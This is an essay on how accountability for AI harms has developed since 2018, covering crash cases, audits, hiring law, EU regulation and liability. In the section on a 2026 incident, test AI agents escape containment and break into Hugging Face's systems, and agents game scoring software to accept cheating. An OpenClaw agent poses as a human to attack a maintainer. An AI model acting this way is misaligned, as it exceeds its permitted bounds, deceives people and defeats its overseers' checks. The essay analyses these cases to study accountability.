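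In November 2019 the investigators gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. They also faulted Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. They traced these failings to an inadequate safety culture and criticised Arizona for insufficient oversight of the tests. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one some months before the crash. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's idea of meaningful human control fits this case well, because Vasquez could brake but Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly.

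Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber. The local prosecutor had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving, so passed the case to a neighbouring county, whose attorney decided in March 2019 that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and received three years of supervised probation.

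The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system she had little control over. The term is a little too generous to Vasquez, who did look away from the road. Uber also faced some consequences. It settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks, Arizona suspended its tests, and the investigators published a detailed account of its failings. But the investigators had no power to punish anyone, and because Uber settled, it never had to defend its decisions to the family in court. AI Now's account explains this outcome better than Matthias's does, because several people were to blame and the one with the least power suffered the most serious consequences.

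### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Hundreds of them got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, which makes this a much harder test than the Uber case.

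California sued OpenAI that November. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The next paragraph alleges that the models "do not behave predictably" and that OpenAI is well aware of this.

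These two claims are compatible. OpenAI may have been unaware that its agents would attack Hugging Face in particular and still have known that agents with advanced hacking skills might attack somebody if they got out. Matthias's strict test of foresight might excuse OpenAI, but under the more ordinary test, the unpredictability of its models counts against it.

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, similarly concludes that saying the model "went rogue" puts accountability in the wrong place. OpenAI had instructed the agents to attempt advanced attacks as part of the test, had reduced their tendency to refuse such requests, and had relied on containment that failed. On the available evidence, the agents kept pursuing the goal they had been given, but outside the boundary. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of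 agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, partly supports his view. He and two colleagues found that the agents had worked for days to get the test's scoring software to accept cheating. The agents were still trying to get a good score, but not in a way that OpenAI wanted.

How much blame OpenAI deserves depends on what it knew beforehand. The Attorney General of California alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The case for culpability is strong if OpenAI's staff saw the signs and carried on. If they missed them, the fault lies in weak monitoring and may be difficult to attribute to any one person. The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but only the incidents before July can show that it should have foreseen this one.

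OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is a reasonable complaint about fairness between companies, but it is a weak defence against the charge of foreseeability, because if every laboratory has identified the problem, OpenAI knew about it. Pusateri also pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since July, which bear on its conduct after the attack.

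The suit also contains a complaint much like AI Now's. Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri says that the company has engaged constructively. The outside investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and Greenblatt from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had invited them and could redact their report, though they wrote that, apart from exceptions they flagged, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. If the attorney general of California has to sue to learn what happened, a person harmed by such agents would have little chance of finding out.

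### Accountability and AI safety

Bonta told reporters that he rejected "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). AI researchers had been arguing about this for years. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had criticised large language models in their 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, replied within days. They objected to the letter's talk of powerful digital minds, and argued that the harm comes from the acts of people and companies and that the law should make the builders accountable for what their products do.

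Many safety researchers would agree that builders should answer for their products, but doubt that this is enough. Courts mostly act after somebody has been harmed. If the harm is a permanent loss of control over AI systems, there may be no working court and no way to undo the damage. Even a lesser catastrophe could cost far more than the company owns, so the threat of liability would not deter it in proportion to the risk. The Attorney General of California quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

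This argument is strong against redress alone but weaker against accountability in general, because people who expect to answer for their decisions tend to make them more carefully. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains that human operators make decisions knowing that misconduct could end their careers, but an AI agent has no career to lose. Punishment falls on the company around the agent, and it influences the agent only if the risk of liability leads the company to set up controls that work before the agent acts. He suggests, for example, that the process that proposes an action should never be the only one to approve and audit it. He opposes making agents responsive to threats by giving them a stake in their own survival, since they might then resist being shut down or hide their faults.

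Gebru and her co-authors are right that talk of rogue machines can help companies avoid blame. But a company could accept full accountability and still not know how to keep its agents within bounds. Safety researchers are trying to solve that technical problem. Accountability determines who has to bear the uncertainty in the meantime. OpenAI, for instance, can decide not to run a test if it cannot show that the test is contained.

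California's suit draws on both sides. Bonta dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI but also cites the employees' warning about permanently losing control. He asks for penalties for what has happened and for a court order to change how OpenAI works before the next accident.

### Whether the causes combine

If machines and institutions both contribute to the gap, they may also make each other worse. Nguyen and colleagues looked for such links in 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. They sorted the causes they found into nine categories, grouped as structural, technological or normative (beliefs and incentives). They recorded a link wherever a source described one cause as producing or strengthening another, and kept the eight links that at least three passages supported.

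Several of these involve both technology and power. Companies keep their models secret for commercial reasons, which makes the systems more opaque than they need to be and therefore harder to supervise while they run. Long supply chains let each company blame another's component, which one engineer compared to the way Boeing might blame a supplier. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that solving the technical problems would not close the gap, because some organisations benefit from it.

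The mechanisms are plausible, and the Houston teachers' scores are a good example of the first. But the method shows what scholars and practitioners believe about the links, not how strong the links are. Three passages is a low threshold, and the researchers had originally conducted the interviews for a broader project. The professionals often described colleagues who had never heard of the ethical standards for their own work, a cause that none of the 15 papers mentioned. This lack of awareness, which involves neither an opaque machine nor a company acting in bad faith, is Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's active responsibility gap.

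Nguyen and colleagues tested their list on OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, and found 17 of their 20 conditions. They acknowledge that they chose an unusually autonomous system, so the high count may partly reflect that choice. In early 2026, an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a popular programming library, after the agent's proposed code was rejected. The agent presented itself as a human programmer, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The agent's independence and the lack of any rule requiring its operator to register both contributed to the gap.

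They go further and argue that in some arrangements accountability is impossible "regardless of effort". This is true only because they mean effort that leaves the arrangement as it is. The only conditions they regard as impossible to fix under any arrangement concern the AI system itself, which cannot feel remorse or go to prison. A lift cannot do these things either, but it doesn't need to if a person or a company can answer in its place. The matplotlib maintainer could not get an answer because the operator was anonymous, and a law could change that.

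## Whether codes, audits and laws have narrowed the gap since 2018

Nobody has measured the whole accountability gap, but there is evidence on four parts of it: whether organisations must disclose that they use an AI system, whether outsiders can inspect the system, whether the people affected can contest its decisions, and whether companies pay when it does harm. In the United States in 2018, the answer to all four was usually no unless somebody sued.

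### Ethics codes

Technology companies responded to the scandals of 2018 mainly by writing principles. After its staff protested against Project Maven, Google published seven and promised not to build AI for weapons. Whittaker and colleagues thought that such codes could give employees a shared language and the public a standard for judging companies' later conduct. They doubted that codes would hold anyone to account, and cited three critics. Lucy Suchman, a scholar of human-computer interaction, called vague principles "vacuous" without bodies to hear appeals and provide redress. Ben Wagner, of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, described ethics as the easy option for those unable or unwilling to regulate. Daniel Greene and colleagues reviewed prominent statements on ethical AI and found that they left moral judgement to a small group of experts. The statements also covered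 how to build AI well, but not whether to build it.

Later events have supported Suchman's criticism. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise about weapons, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. That position may be reasonable, but no outsider could hold Google to the original promise.

AI Now also cited *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018), which reports an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, and saw a short version of the code. The others read only that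 the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then considered 11 short dilemmas, such as whether to copy company data to a personal drive to work at home, and chose between two actions or answered "unsure". The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

This is weaker evidence than AI Now's brief mention suggests. A study with groups this size could easily miss a modest effect, and people may not do what they say they would. The comparison group had also just read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general appeal rather than with no mention of ethics. McNamara and colleagues cite several studies from other fields in which codes did reduce unethical choices. Nobody enforced the code in the experiment, so the result cannot show what an enforced code would do.

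In a secondary finding, none of the 19 students who mentioned Volkswagen's emissions scandal would write software to cheat a test, while some of the other students would. Perhaps seeing a scandal cost a company $30 billion teaches engineers something that a code of ethics does not, although students who follow the news may differ in other ways too.

### Auditing from the inside

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, tried to turn principles into a procedure. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, and Deborah Raji was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, which has Google among its partners. They propose that a dedicated team of employees audit an AI product before its launch, in five stages:

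1. *Scoping.* The auditors study what the product is for, then write an ethical review and an assessment of whom it might harm and how badly.
2. *Mapping.* They record who built which part, interview the engineers and start a list of ways the system could fail, a technique from aerospace.
3. *Artifact collection.* They check that the product team has supplied its documents. These include a datasheet on where the data came from and a "model card" on the model's intended uses and its performance for different groups.
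4. *Testing.* They try to make the system fail, and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. *Reflection.* They agree a plan for repairs with the engineers and compile a history of the design and a summary report.

One of their invented examples is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The audit shows that the booth may not work for autistic people and people from cultures with different customs about smiling, so the company might retrain the model on more varied faces. Another example is software that predicts child abuse. A missed case could end in a child's death, and a false alarm could break up a family, so the company might cancel the project.

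AI Now was concerned with the gap between a company and the people it harmed. Raji and colleagues' audit measures how far a company's product falls short of the company's own principles. Engineers can work on that shortfall because there are tests they can run and documents they can file. But a company could meet all of its own principles and still owe no explanation to anyone outside.

There is a good case for internal auditing. Outside auditors can usually only feed a system inputs and study its outputs, often after it has hurt people. Employees can examine the training data and unfinished models that companies guard as trade secrets, and can stop a launch. Internal audit documents could also help outside investigators later.

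The objection is that the company keeps all the power. It writes the principles, chooses which products to audit, and decides whether to publish the results or act on them. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests and that audits could become "reputation management", and they regard internal audit as only one check among several. The later careers of two co-authors support the objection. Timnit Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over the *Stochastic Parrots* paper. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell two months later, saying she had broken its rules by moving confidential files. Whoever was right, auditors are in a weak position if the company they audit can end their employment.

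AI Now took the objection further in *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023), which argued that relying on audits would entrench the large technology companies and distract from stronger remedies. In 2018 the institute had asked for outside experts to audit important systems. Its emphasis had changed, but it had not quite reversed its position, since its main complaint was about audits that replace firm rules.

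### New York's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audits compare how often a tool favours different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. American regulators have traditionally regarded a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum and relies on publicity to shame employers and inform applicants.

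Employers have disclosed little. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked up 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges for itself whether it uses a tool in one of these ways, and outsiders cannot check. Employers with embarrassing audit results have a reason to decide that the law does not apply to them.

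The published audits are often poor. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 of them from the law's first 16 months and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Some audits used randomly generated scores instead of the tool's real ones. Most of the reported ratios were above 0.8, but 70% could have been below that if the applicants with missing data all belonged to a single group. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, but under a milder one the figure was still 28%.

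The state comptroller's audit of December 2025, the newest official review of the law, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. In addition, 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. This matters because the department waits for complaints, and applicants who receive no notice don't know they have anything to complain about. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommended changes.

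Disclosure has still improved since 2018, when researchers had no such audits to examine. The city also publishes an annual list of its agencies' algorithmic tools, and the March 2026 list was the longest yet. But agencies choose what to report, a weakness that the state comptroller raised again that year, according to City & State (2026). Europe has required companies since August 2026 to tell people when they are dealing with certain AI systems.

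### Inspection

Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that New York's rules leave independent auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Most employers lease their tools, so the vendor may refuse to show the model to the employer or the auditor. The Houston school district had the same problem.

The European Union has gone much further. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained powers over providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. It can demand documents and access to the models, order corrections, and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Evaluators working for the Commission may even get the source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* No regulator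 had comparable powers over AI companies in 2018.

The first serious test of the EU's rules is approaching. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations into agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other companies could open that month. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Some argue that the Act's exemption for research covers the tests from which the agents escaped. If they are right, the Commission could inspect a finished product but not those tests.

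These powers also belong to the Commission, not to people who have lost a job or a benefit. The parts of the Act closest to AI Now's cases are its rules for "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring and welfare, which the EU has postponed until December 2027.

The United States relies on voluntary promises from companies. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later. Outside auditors are an improvement on employees, but the companies will hire the auditors themselves, and New York's experience suggests that independence achieves little unless auditors have access and somebody checks their work.

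### Contesting a decision

Americans have gained least here. Under New York's hiring law, employers must notify applicants that they can ask for an alternative to the automated tool, but they do not have to provide one unless another law requires it. Applicants cannot sue under the hiring law either. Since April 2025, the White House has directed federal agencies to offer human review and appeals when AI plays a major part in important decisions about people. This would not have helped Tammy Dobbs, because a state agency cut her care.

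Older laws have achieved more. Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination, saying that its screening software helped to reject him for more than a hundred jobs. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed his case to proceed on the theory that a software vendor can be liable as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she let other applicants over 40 join his age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, but they gave applicants a way to sue the vendors that New York's law leaves out.

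Since May 2018, before AI Now wrote its report, EU data protection law has let people contest decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect them. The EU's highest court strengthened this right in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh that claim against her rights. Such a rule would have helped the Houston teachers. Its main weakness is that an organisation may try to escape it by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

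### Paying for harm

Whittaker and colleagues complained that neither Uber nor Tesla "suffered serious consequences" after fatal crashes involving their automated cars. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in Florida. George McGee was driving with Tesla's Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

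Tesla blamed McGee alone because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The award included $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had said it would appeal the verdict, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn it.

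This outcome was very different from that of the Uber case, in which only the person in the driving seat faced criminal charges, but it took six years. According to The Washington Post, the plaintiffs also had to hire an expert to recover crash data that Tesla had said it could not find. Tesla's lawyer called its handling of the data clumsy but denied that it had hidden anything. The verdict shows that a company can face serious consequences, but that may not be the usual result, because few people with smaller losses could find lawyers willing to take on such a case.

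New EU product liability rules make some claims easier. They treat software as a product and are due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. Injured people have to show that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the company to hand over evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must also consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold.

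These rules would help only some of Matthias's victims. The child knocked over by a robot dog might win compensation even if nobody deserved blame. The executive stranded on the 34th floor would get nothing, because the rules cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. They don't cover discrimination either. In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law that would have made it easier to prove fault in a wider range of cases, including discriminatory hiring, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement.

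### Whistleblowers

California has adopted part of AI Now's proposal to protect employees who speak out. Since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models may not punish staff responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. But the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which excludes nearly everything in AI Now's report. It also doesn't protect leaks to journalists, such as those about Project Maven. In August 2026, the EU extended its whistleblower protection to cover breaches of the AI Act.

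A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard such cases are to judge from outside. The Associated Press reported in October 2026 that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI says an investigation found they had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He says talking to METR was his job.

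Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can raise a legitimate concern and still mishandle confidential material. OpenAI holds most of the evidence. Even if Korbak is right, California's new law may not help him, because it does not list private evaluators as recipients. The three also say they fear the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety.

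### Stronger rules or fewer

AI Now has become more ambitious. Its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, argues that the important question is whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, not whether products such as ChatGPT are useful. The report calls for firm limits on what companies may do, action against their market dominance, and more organising by workers and local communities.

New York's results give AI Now some reason to distrust audits. But a simpler explanation is that the city let employers decide whether the law applied to them and then barely enforced it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public register and a standard format for audits. New York has tried neither, so its results are a better argument against weak audit laws than against audit laws in general.

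Others think existing law is enough. The Tesla verdict came from ordinary product liability law, and Mobley is relying on discrimination laws that are decades old. In 2023 four American federal agencies said that the laws they enforced already applied to automated systems. But these laws also depend on enforcement, and in 2025 one of the four, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, stopped pursuing complaints about practices that disadvantage a group without any intent to discriminate, which is the usual complaint about hiring software.

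Many companies go further and say the new duties are already too heavy. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the EU to pause the AI Act for two years, complaining of unclear and overlapping rules. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, arguing similarly that fifty different sets of rules would hold back American companies. These complaints are a good argument against making employers pay for audits that use random numbers, but a much weaker one against requiring an agency to give someone like Dobbs a reason for cutting her care and a chance to have the decision changed.
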